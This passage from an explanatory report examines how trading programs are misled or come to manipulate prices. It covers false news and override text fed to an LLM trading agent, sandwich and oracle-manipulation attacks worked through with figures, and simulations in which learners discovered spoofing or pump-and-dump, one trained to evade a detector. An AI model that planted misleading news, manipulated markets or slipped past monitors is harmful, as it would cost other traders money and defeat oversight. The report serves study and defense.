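All of the differences after April 2009 are statistically significant, and none of the earlier ones are. About 13% of the two-minute price movement normally came in the first five seconds, so an extra 1.3 percentage points is an increase of about a tenth. The shares also became slightly harder to trade right after a flagged article, probably because market makers did not want to trade with people who had received the scores first.

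This is much better evidence that programs trade on news scores and that their trading moves prices than anything from April 2013. It also suggests that a mistake usually has a tiny effect. The version published in 2020 describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected. RavenPack was only one of several providers, so the total effect of news-reading software was probably larger. An average can also hide a few serious cases.

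The S&P 500 fell 0.93% after the hacked tweet, almost 200 times the average distortion. One reason is that RavenPack's mistakes concerned genuine articles, so a trader could spot one by reading the text. The software had not misunderstood the false Associated Press message, so reading it more carefully would not have helped anyone. Traders needed new information from the White House or the agency, and until it came they had good reason to sell.

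### The tariff headline of April 2025

On April 7, 2025, American share prices were falling after President Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most countries. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. Less than two hours later, a headline claimed Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

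Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed the next half hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an account on X with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers, repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on CNBC, a business news channel, mention it while trying to explain the rally; a banner follows |
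| 10:33 | A CNBC correspondent reports that the White House calls it "fake news" |

Reuters also published the claim, citing CNBC, and later withdrew it. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain, according to Roberts's *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (2025). Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* puts the swings between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion. The index closed 0.2% down, according to Axios. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs.

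Michigan Public traces the swings to X, but prices began to rise two minutes before the first post that Czopek found. Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09. NBC News could not establish who first wrote the headline.

People carried out nearly every step that journalists have documented. They distorted Hassett's answer, passed it on, read it out on television and published it on a newswire. Programs that act on headlines may have bought shares in the first minute, and other programs probably bought because the price was rising, but no public record shows how much either group bought.

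The rising price also helped to spread the headline. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the headline had seemed credible "given the market movement". CNBC's presenters were looking for a reason for the rally when they mentioned it. The false report raised prices, and people took the higher prices as evidence that the report was true. Anyone who repeated it for that reason gave other traders, and perhaps their software, a further reason to buy. A program that only places orders can contribute to this loop by buying.

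### Misleading text and language-model traders

An outsider who wants to influence a program that uses only prices and orders has to place orders. Sarao, for example, kept large sell orders in the book at the risk that someone would accept them. A program that also uses public text can still only place orders, but anyone who can publish text that reaches it can influence those orders. The Associated Press hackers did this without needing money or access to an exchange.

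Ordinary investors are beginning to use programs of this kind. Wang and Saxena report that in 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts to trade. To test how easily such agents can be misled, they built a simple trading agent around a language model and added invented news to the real information it received. In roughly 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 American stocks, false news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average. Text ordering the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded only 14% of the time.

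An agent can reject a command that conflicts with its instructions, but it is instructed to trade on news, and a false report looks like news. Wang and Saxena found that larger models were only partly protected against false reports. A more capable model may notice that a story is implausible, but it cannot confirm a plausible one from the text alone.

The 62% figure is not a forecast for real markets. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the agent's action or in the number of shares, and an agent that trades on news *should* change its decision when the news changes. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and its simulated orders could not move prices. Success rates also vary between studies. In AutoRedTrader, a study with Bitcoin data that Wang and Saxena cite, misinformation worked about 27% of the time. In another study, by Rizvani and colleagues, manipulated headlines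 on a single day cut a simulated system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

Dividing the decision among several models helped in some arrangements. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false news still succeeded 74% of the time when the models debated as equals, but only 9% of the time when they worked in a hierarchy. A study they cite, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, concluded that no arrangement is robust in itself.

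A more direct defense is to check where a report came from and whether other outlets confirm it. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that did both. But a trader who waits for confirmation gives up the first few seconds, which subscribers to fast news scores pay for. Confirmation can also be worthless if the outlets copy one another. On April 7, 2025, a program that waited for a second source would have found the tariff headline on CNBC and then at Reuters, which had taken it from CNBC.

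## Blockchain trading bots and contracts that act on prices automatically

During the gilt crisis of 2022, people made the main decisions, and the Bank of England had five days to step in. On a blockchain, a program can read a price, determine that a loan is no longer safe and transfer the collateral to a buyer within seconds, without human intervention.

### Contracts, pools and the public queue

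A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, adding a new batch, or *block*, every few seconds or minutes. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it a transaction. On Ethereum, a blockchain built for such programs, smart contracts run exchanges, make loans and issue digital assets called *tokens*.

A new transaction usually waits in a public queue until a block producer puts it into a block. Anyone can read the queue, so other traders can see an order before it executes. The sender offers a fee, and block producers generally favor transactions with higher fees.

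Many blockchain exchanges have no limit order book. A contract holds a *pool* of two assets and trades with anyone, usually by the rule

x × y = k

where x is the number of tokens in the pool, y is the number of dollars (in practice, tokens that track the dollar) and k is a constant. The price for a very small trade is y/x.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so the price is $1 and k is 1,000,000. A buyer pays in $1,000, which raises the pool's dollars to $2,000. To keep k the same, the pool must hold 500 tokens, so the buyer gets the other 500 at an average price of $2. The price for the next trade is $2,000 / 500, or $4.

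A public formula determines market impact in such a pool. If the buyer immediately sells the 500 tokens back, the pool pays out $1,000 and the price returns to $1. Ignoring fees, a round trip on its own earns nothing, so the pool does not allow price manipulation in Huberman and Stanzl's sense. To profit from moving the price, a trader needs somebody else's trade or another contract that acts on the price.

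### Profit from the order of transactions

*Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea as "miner extractable value" because computers called miners produced Ethereum's blocks at the time. Trading bots that don't produce blocks can compete for the same profit by paying for a good position in a block.

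Arbitrage is the simplest source of profit for trading bots. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, so it can differ from prices elsewhere until an arbitrageur brings it back in line. On a blockchain, one transaction can contain both the purchase and the sale, and if either fails, neither takes effect. A bot that buys a token for 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and sells it for 3 in the same transaction therefore cannot get stuck with the token. Daian and colleagues found a case from November 2018 in which someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error, and a bot profited from the difference.

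A *sandwich* places one trade before someone else's and another after it. Suppose a user sends a $100 purchase to the pool described above. A bot sees it in the queue and pays to have its own trades on either side:

| Trade | Paid in | Received | Price afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | $100 | 90.9 tokens | $1.21 |
| User buys | $100 | 75.8 tokens | $1.44 |
| Bot sells | 90.9 tokens | $118 | $1.17 |

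The bot earns $18 before fees. The user gets a sixth fewer tokens than the 90.9 they would have received without it. Users can set a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but a strict minimum also makes trades fail when the price moves for reasons unrelated to bots.

Liquidations are a third source. A lending contract typically tracks a borrower's *health factor*:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) / debt

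With a threshold of 80%, a $1,500 debt against $2,000 of collateral has a health factor of 1.07. If the collateral's value falls to $1,800, the health factor drops to 0.96, and the contract lets anyone repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount. With a 5% bonus, a bot that repays $700 gets collateral worth $735. Many bots watch for such loans, and the first to have its transaction accepted gets the bonus.

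Trading bots compete by raising their fees. In one auction that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot offered a fee of 25.10 per unit of computation. A rival bid 25.00 and raised it to 28.75 about three hundredths of a second later, and the first bot answered with 28.81 almost at once. The whole exchange of bids took less than 1.7 seconds.

Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million by 2019 from trades that were certain to make a profit. This estimate is old and excludes all riskier strategies. A single incident in April 2023 involved about four times as much money, but that sum reflects how much some bots put at risk, not how much bots earn in a year.

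### When trading profits reward attacks on the record

Daian and colleagues' most serious claim was that arbitrage profits could make the blockchain itself less reliable. A blockchain is a reliable record only if block producers keep adding to the newest block. Suppose a producer normally earns 2 ether for a new block, and the block before it contained 100 ether of arbitrage profit. The producer may earn more by making a rival version of the earlier block and taking the arbitrage for itself. Daian and colleagues called the more extreme form, in which producers rewrite older blocks to collect past profits, a *time-bandit attack*. They calculated that the profits and fees from arbitrage bots were already large enough to make such attacks feasible on Ethereum.

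They calculated that miners had an incentive to rewrite Ethereum's history, but did not report that any miners had done so. In 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with *validators*, who put down deposits that they can lose for misconduct, so the 2019 figures no longer apply directly.

The April 2023 incident shows that a penalty can still be far too small. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, ran an Ethereum validator. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, which relays a CoinDesk report, they placed eight bait transactions in the public queue to attract sandwich bots. An intermediary called a relay kept the bots' own trades private by hiding each block's contents until the validator had signed a commitment to the block. The brothers' validator signed an invalid block header, and the relay released the contents without checking it.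 The brothers then built a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

The bots lost about $25 million in 12 seconds. The validator's penalty was about 1 ether, a few thousand dollars at most. The brothers had the motive that Daian and colleagues had described for time-bandit attacks, but this was not one, because they changed a block that was still being made and left older blocks alone.

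### Borrowing against an inflated price

A smart contract cannot judge what a token is worth. It reads a number from a *price oracle*, which may be a pool on the same blockchain or a feed of prices from other exchanges. (Oracles can also report events, as in prediction markets, where people dispute how bets should settle.)

Suppose a lending contract uses the pool above as its oracle. A trader spends $1,000 on 500 tokens, which raises the price to $4. The trader then posts the tokens as collateral, and the contract values them at $2,000 and lends 75% of that, or $1,500. The trader keeps the $1,500, never repays, and is $500 ahead.

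Arbitrageurs then buy 500 tokens elsewhere for $1 each and sell them to the pool for $1,000, which returns the price to $1 and earns them $500. The lender has paid out $1,500 and holds tokens worth $500. Its $1,000 loss equals the combined gains of the trader and the arbitrageurs.

More generally, a trader who spends s dollars in a pool that held D dollars can borrow

loan = ℓ × s × (1 + s/D)

where ℓ is the fraction of the collateral's value that the lender will lend. The attack makes money when the loan is larger than s. With ℓ at 75%, the trader has to spend more than a third of D. That is $333 in this small pool and about $3.3 million in a pool with $10 million. If the lender lends only 50%, the trader has to spend more than D itself.

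The lender overvalues the 500 tokens because it multiplies them by the price of the next small trade. If it tried to sell all 500 back to the pool, it would get $1,000 at most. Because a single transaction can include both the purchase and the loan, arbitrageurs may have no chance to correct the price in between.

A program that can only place orders could not take out the loan, but it could still sell tokens into the pool until other people's loans looked unsafe to the lending contract, which would then start liquidating them. If the program's owner had bet on a lower price, they could profit even though the program had only traded.

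### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg carried out a scheme of this kind in October 2022 on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, the platform's token. His collateral was a position in MNGO *perpetuals*, which are futures contracts without an end date. As the price rose, Mango let him borrow more against the position, and he withdrew about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency. He later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

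In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department described the case as the first criminal case about open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false statement.

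Eisenberg argued that he had used the platform as its designers built it. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that users of its "borrow" function were obliged to repay. Eisenberg also had not lied about his collateral, since the platform measured its value automatically.

Prosecutors appealed and argued in a brief filed on December 22, 2025, that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They pointed out that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also rejected the idea that fraud against a program differs from fraud against people. They wrote that banks also use software to approve loans, and that the people who controlled Mango could pause it and did so after Eisenberg's withdrawals.

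The acquittal gives only limited support to the "rules as written" defense. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court gave weight to Mango's design only when it considered what Eisenberg did on Mango, and that it judged his alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by the effect on the wider market. Even if Eisenberg told no lie about his collateral, the platform measured a price he had produced himself, which is poor evidence of what a lender could have sold the position for.

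Judge Jessica Clarke relied on the wire-fraud reasoning in the Eisenberg ruling when she acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers on November 16, 2026, after a jury failed to agree on a verdict. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that she distinguished the case from spoofing, the offense to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. Spoofers break the rules of a regulated market, so their orders can amount to false statements about supply and demand. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Her ruling did not address whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime.

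The same trick can therefore have different legal consequences depending on whether a market has written rules. A platform can change those consequences by adopting binding terms, but it still cannot recover money from someone nobody can identify.

### The liquidations of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, the American government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices crashed. Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, more than on any earlier day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Traders' own losses were smaller, because the figure includes the borrowed part of each position.

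Some exchanges could not close losing positions fast enough to cover what the traders owed. Exchanges normally pay such shortfalls from an insurance fund. When the fund runs out, they use *auto-deleveraging*, closing the positions of traders on the winning side. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes October 10 and 11 as the largest use of this measure so far, with several exchanges using it at once. A trader who owned a token and had bet against it as a hedge could lose the hedge during the crash.

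On Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, auto-deleveraging closed about $2.05 billion of positions that day. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), this happened in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. The first of three waves mostly hit smaller tokens, and the third mostly hit large ones such as bitcoin and ether. Several thinly traded tokens fell by more than 50%, while bitcoin, ether and Solana's token fell by roughly 10% to 20%.

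The tariff announcement is the obvious explanation for the crash. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven cryptocurrency crashes and classes this one as externally triggered, because prices beforehand did not show the statistical pattern that can precede a collapse that starts within the market. According to the study, however, this label does not establish a cause. Prices did show the pattern before an April 2025 crash that also followed tariff news.

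Forced selling is a second explanation, compatible with the first because liquidations can deepen a fall that news started, as in the gilt market. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes the chain reaction as "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation led to fewer than one more on average, so the selling would eventually have stopped by itself. The losses in small tokens also suggest forced selling, because tariffs on Chinese goods give investors little reason to value an obscure token at half its price an hour earlier.

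The third explanation involves price feeds. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade". A *depeg* occurs when a token meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar, trades below it. Suppose a trader has posted $1 million of such tokens as collateral, and their price drops to 70 cents on one exchange but stays at a dollar elsewhere. If the exchange values collateral at its own price, the collateral counts for only $700,000, and the trader may face liquidation even if their other positions have not changed. The liquidation may involve selling the same tokens, which lowers the price again.

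This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, no longer publishes its files on individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* infers intraday forced selling from indirect signs, such as the number of open contracts. The detailed trading log behind *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* begins in May 2025, so it covers only one of the paper's seven crashes. Nobody yet knows how much of the $19 billion was due to bad price feeds, and the share could be small.

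### Defenses and their costs

A lender can protect itself from brief manipulation by using an average price. Suppose the oracle averages the price over 30 minutes and the trader in the pool example holds it at $4 for one minute. The average is then $1.10, so the lender values the 500 tokens at $550 and lends about $412 against tokens that cost the trader $1,000. To raise the average much further, the trader would have to keep buying from arbitrageurs for most of the half hour.

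An average also lags behind a real fall in price. If the price drops from $1 to 50 cents and stays there, the 30-minute average is still 83 cents after ten minutes. A borrower could buy 1,000 tokens elsewhere for $500, post them as collateral valued at $833, borrow 75% of that value, and never repay, making a profit of about $125. The lender is safe at that moment only if it lends no more than 60% of that value. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) explains that lenders using delayed prices generally have to set lower limits, so honest borrowers must put up more collateral.

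Delays also tend to grow when they do the most harm. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) notes that volatile markets raise the reward for manipulating an oracle and also congest the blockchain, which can delay price updates and liquidations. A lending contract may then treat a loan as healthy when the collateral no longer covers it. Faster liquidation bots help, but they still compete for limited space in each block.

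Reading prices from several exchanges makes manipulation more expensive, since the trader has to move more than one market. This offers less protection for a token like MNGO that trades thinly everywhere. If the prices come from outside the blockchain, the lender must also trust whoever supplies them.

Trading fees discourage another form of manipulation, in which a liquidator moves a price within a single block, just far enough to make a healthy loan look unsafe. The bonus for such a liquidation may be small, so a modest fee can make it unprofitable. A fee does little against a large attack, however, and at 0.3% the trader in the oracle example would have paid $3. Ordinary traders also have to pay the fee.

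Users can avoid sandwich bots by sending their transactions privately to block producers instead of through the public queue. They then depend on intermediaries to keep the transactions secret, which the relay in the Peraire-Bueno case failed to do.

People can still intervene if they have kept the power to do so. Mango's operators paused their platform, and DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack. But whoever has that power can also freeze or move honest users' money, which many users chose a blockchain to avoid. Intervention is also slower than the contracts themselves. A contract can lend within seconds, so its operators will usually learn of an attack after the money has gone.

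## Trading systems that learn to manipulate prices from profit alone

Navinder Sarao and Avraham Eisenberg both set out to move prices. A program trained only to make money might learn to do so without being told to. Several researchers have tested this in simulated markets and reached similar-sounding conclusions, but in some experiments the designers had built in most of the manipulation, while in others the program had to find it.

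### Spoofing as a ready-made action

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) built the most into their model. They represented a trader in a rising market as a piece on a small grid, where each square stands for a level of portfolio growth. The trader moves by buying or selling either of two contracts. It can make each of these four trades honestly or with spoofing, or it can do nothing. One square is blocked to represent a contract that is hard to trade, and spoofing can move the block to another square.

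Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and reaching the target adds 1. The researchers gave these rules to value iteration, a planning procedure that computes the best action for every square, so nothing in the model learned by trial and error.

When spoofing cost no more than honest trading, it was among the best actions in seven of the eight positions. From one of those positions, spoofing reached the target in two steps instead of four. Raising the cost of every spoofing action to 4.53, as a fine would, left only honest trades optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it remained optimal in some positions even when it shifted the block only one time in ten.

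Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose this grid knowing that spoofing might not be optimal in other grids. Their model can show when spoofing is profitable for a trader who already knows how to do it, but not whether a program would invent it.

### A pump and dump against trend followers

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, simulated a trading session in which a program could buy one share, sell one share or wait at each of 800 points. The list of actions did not include manipulation, and the program's reward was its profit at the end.

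The other 900 traders placed orders in a limit order book for a single stock. Each of them forecast the price from its distance to a fixed fundamental value, its recent trend and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight on the trend from between 0 and 100 and the other two weights from between 0 and 1, so nearly all of these traders mainly followed trends.

The program learned through a *genetic algorithm*, a search that imitates evolution. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions and ran each list through the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, then made new ones by splicing those together and changing some actions at random. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated sessions, the best list carried out a *pump and dump*, buying to drive up a price and then selling to the people who follow. The program bought heavily early in the session. The trend followers kept pushing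 the price up after its purchases slowed, and it sold at the higher prices.

The program therefore found the manipulation itself, although in a market full of traders who were easy to exploit. It also had an advantage no real trader has. Every session used the same random numbers, so the other traders behaved identically whenever the program did. The search produced a list of actions that worked in one session, rather than a rule the program could apply in others. Mizuta ran the full experiment once and argued that one success proves such a discovery is possible. That is correct, but one run cannot show how easily it happens.

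### Why replayed prices cannot teach a program to move them

Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the program's orders. This time the program mostly bought shares when they were priced below their fundamental value, and no manipulation appeared.

Developers often evaluate trading programs this way, by replaying historical prices (*backtesting*). Suppose the records show a price of $50.00 at 10:00 and $50.02 at 10:01. Whether the program buys one share at 10:00 or a million, the next price in the replay is $50.02. The program is never rewarded for moving the price, so training cannot teach it to do so.

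A program trained by replay never learns that large orders are expensive. A developer may therefore add a formula for market impact, which then determines what the program can learn. Huberman and Stanzl proved that a formula with curved permanent impact can make round trips profitable, so a developer who chose an inaccurate formula for convenience could unintentionally teach a program to manipulate prices. A program can also learn about market impact from records of the firm's own past orders, which include the market's response.

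Simulators with a full order book respond to every order, but their designers can make manipulation harder to learn. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, trained a market-making program in a simulated book that reacts to its orders. They limited it to placing and cancelling orders at the best prices, and charged it a fee to prevent "costless unrealistic round-trips". The program learned to profit from the price movement caused by another trader's large order after the researchers gave it a signal that such an order was under way. Before this extra training, in a market without the large order, it had earned an average annualized Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of about 129, which is implausibly high for a real strategy and shows that profits can be much easier to make in simulated markets.

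### Putting together the parts of a spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave a trading program the components of spoofing and left it to combine them. The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders, who acted on private valuations, and 10 fast traders, who predicted short-term price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book.

The learning program could buy shares immediately, place a resting order to buy slightly below the market, sell what it held, cancel or replace its resting orders, or do nothing. Its only inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether selling would meet its profit target. Its reward was the profit on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that continually updates an estimate of the long-term reward from each action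 in each situation. Byrd trained it for 10 simulated days and tested it on 10 more.

None of these actions is spoofing by itself. To spoof, the program has to buy shares, place large buy orders that aren't meant to be filled, wait for the order-book readers to raise the price, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. Byrd had already checked with a hand-written program that this sequence made money in the simulated market. Byrd also fixed the size of the resting orders. The learner's average daily profit rose from about $24,000 with orders of 750 shares to about $121,000 with orders of 1,500.

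To identify spoofing, Byrd trained a *recognizer*, a neural network that reads 20 consecutive actions and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its examples of spoofing came from the hand-written program. Byrd then used the recognizer to correct the reward for profitable sales:

corrected reward = reward × (1 − recognizer's score)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. A second method leaves the reward alone and makes the program less likely to choose any action that would raise the score. The table gives the results, using resting orders of 2,500 shares for the learners that could place them:

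| Trading program | Recognizer's average score | Average daily profit | Average daily loss of each order-book reader, except the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Same, with corrected reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
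| Same, with adjusted choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Either correction reduced the program's profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concluded that the corrected programs had learned to make money without spoofing. The last column gives reason to doubt this, because the order-book readers still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did against the learner that could not place resting orders. The recognizer considers only the type and direction of each action, not its price or size, so the corrected programs may have learned to mislead the same traders in ways it does not flag. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only prevent behavior the recognizer detects.

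Spoofing was also an inefficient way to take money. If the figures are averages per trader, the gains and losses add up to roughly zero, and the 10 order-book readers lost about $7 million a day in total. The learner kept less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders, because the distorted prices gave them better deals.

Byrd's restricted learner, like Mizuta's program, could only buy, sell or wait. Byrd's learner earned a modest profit without manipulating prices, while Mizuta's program learned to pump and dump. This was probably because Mizuta's simulated market was full of trend followers and Byrd's had none. A program that can't place resting orders or cancel them can't spoof, but its buying and selling can still move prices in a market where other traders follow the trend.

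Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, modeled a market maker that learns how to trade and found that it spoofs more often when it is more willing to risk holding a large inventory. A developer might raise that tolerance only to increase trading and get more spoofing as a result.

### Losing on trades to gain on a benchmark

A trader can profit from a distorted price while losing money on the trades that distort it. A *financial benchmark* is a figure, calculated from market data, that sets the payments on contracts elsewhere. If a trader's contracts gain $10,000 for each cent the benchmark rises, losing $3,000 on trades that raise it by a cent leaves a profit of $7,000.

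Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market where one trader also held contracts tied to a benchmark price. The other traders had no stake in the benchmark and followed simple, partly random rules. The manipulator used either simple rules or a strategy that a neural network learned through reinforcement learning. Manipulating the benchmark reduced its profit in the market, but it gained more than that on the contracts. Anyone holding the opposite side of those contracts would lose.

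The designers gave the trader a motive to manipulate prices when they gave it the contracts, but it learned which trades to make on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, uses the result as an example of a program "misleading others about market conditions". This description doesn't fit the simulation well, because the other traders did not try to learn anything from prices or orders, so the program had nobody in the market to mislead. It harmed people outside the market through the contracts.

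### Twenty purchases and one sale

Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the other traders and let a formula set the price. When the learning program trades v units, with v negative for a sale,

new price = old price + θ × sign(v) × |v|^0.1 + noise

Because the exponent is 0.1, a purchase ten times as large has only about 26% more permanent impact on the price, so a trader can raise the price cheaply with many small purchases. Temporary impact costs the program another κ × |v| on each unit it trades. The researchers set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003.

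The program started each session with no holding and had to end with none after 21 steps. At each step, it took its holding, the time and the price as inputs and chose how much to trade. It consisted of two neural networks, one that proposed trades and one that estimated future reward. By the end of 500 training sessions, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last step.

Its main rival was a procedure that already had the correct formula but not the three numbers in it that describe impact. The procedure estimated these from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders of the ordinary kind, then computed the most profitable round trip. For comparison, Tsaknaki and colleagues also computed good round trips from the true numbers. They tested each strategy in 1,000 new sessions, at three levels of volatility per step. The table shows average profit in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money:

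| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.0030) | Low (0.0020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers, one buying speed and one selling speed | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True numbers, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Numbers estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 sessions | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit. At intermediate volatility, the learner did (p = 0.01), while the estimation procedure lost heavily with 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000. Underestimating temporary impact makes huge trades look profitable, which probably explains the heavy losses. At low volatility, the procedure earned more than the learner, but only with ten times as much data.

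The learner's success at intermediate volatility is easy to overstate, because the learner looked more reliable than the best strategy mainly by trading less. The best strategy earned five times as much there, but its profit was not statistically significant because it took larger positions and its profits varied more.

It is also hard to say which column is closest to a real market. The researchers based the high figure on how much Microsoft's share price typically moves over the life of a large order, but their model applies that whole movement at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, the movement would be about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the intermediate level. However, the researchers had set the impact coefficients in proportion to the high figure.

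### What the reward formula gives away

The learner's reward raises a more serious problem. A trader who buys v units pays out money, so the cash flow at each step is roughly

−price × v − κ × v²

The reward in the main experiment was instead

+price × v − κ × v²

The learner therefore received reward for spending money. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this formula favors buying at every step, and that the learner switched to selling first when they reversed the sign. Each session also had to end with no holding, so the learner had to sell after its 20 purchases. The learner also discounted later rewards by 1% a step, which favors buying early to collect the reward and selling late to delay the penalty, even if the trades do not move the price.

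The pattern that looks like a pump and dump could therefore have come largely from the reward and the closing rule. Reversing the sign gives the correct cash flow but doesn't settle the question, because selling brings in cash at once and so also looks attractive when each step is judged alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues report the direction and size of the trades in that version, but not the profit. They also don't report training the same program with linear impact, which would be a better check because no round trip in this model makes money under linear impact. If the program still bought for 20 steps, the pattern would not be evidence that it had discovered manipulation.

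The learner did find a profitable trade size, which the reward formula reveals less directly. By the paper's profit formula, 20 equal purchases and one sale lose money if each purchase is larger than about 0.14 units, because the final sale becomes too expensive. The best size is about 0.07 units, which earns 0.0005 on average, the same as the learner's result. A program that maximized only the immediate reward would have bought far more, probably up to the limit of 15 units, but the learner's trades became smaller during training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a program can tune a manipulative round trip than that it can invent one.

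### How far the simulated victims drive the results

Every successful manipulation in these experiments depended on something that reacted mechanically to the learner. Mizuta's trend followers chased rising prices, Byrd's fast traders relied on the order book, and the formula used by Tsaknaki and colleagues could not adapt. Gu et al. (2024) make this dependence explicit in their simulations, where spoofing can mislead only the traders that use the order book to predict prices, because the rest ignore it.

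Real traders can be fooled too, as Sarao's orders misled the people and programs that read them. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one for a record $920 million. But a real firm that lost $757,000 a day, as the average order-book reader did in Byrd's simulation, would change its strategy or stop trading, while the simulated firms kept using the same strategy day after day. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that manipulation can be profitable against traders with fixed habits, but poor evidence of how much it would earn in real markets or how long it would keep working.

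### The missing evidence from live markets

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, states that spoofing by trading programs "arises often". The studies it cites as evidence that programs have learned to spoof were done in simulations. In one of them, a program disguised its spoofing as market making. According to Byrd, its designers trained a spoofing program to evade a detector, so it learned only the disguise.

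None of these works reports a confirmed case of a program that discovered manipulation on its own in a live market, and no such case appears to be public. Outsiders would struggle to spot one because orders are anonymous and they cannot reconstruct a single trader's sequence of actions. An exchange or regulator can reconstruct that sequence, but it would also need to know how the firm trained the program to determine whether the program discovered the manipulation or was instructed to do it. This difference also matters legally because the American definition of spoofing depends on intent.

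Learning to manipulate by trading with real money would also be slow, since volatility makes small profits hard to detect. In the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, a firm would need about 950 round trips to detect the learner's average profit at intermediate volatility and about 30,000 at high volatility. A program is therefore more likely to learn manipulation in a simulator, where millions of sessions cost little, and then use it in the market. Whether it works there depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble the real ones.

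## Groups of learning traders: collusion, coordinated bubbles and shared models

Mizuta and Byrd each trained one program in a market of traders that did not learn. If several firms use learning programs, what each program learns depends partly on what the others do. The programs may then settle into *tacit collusion*, in which traders keep profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

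### What traders gain by holding back

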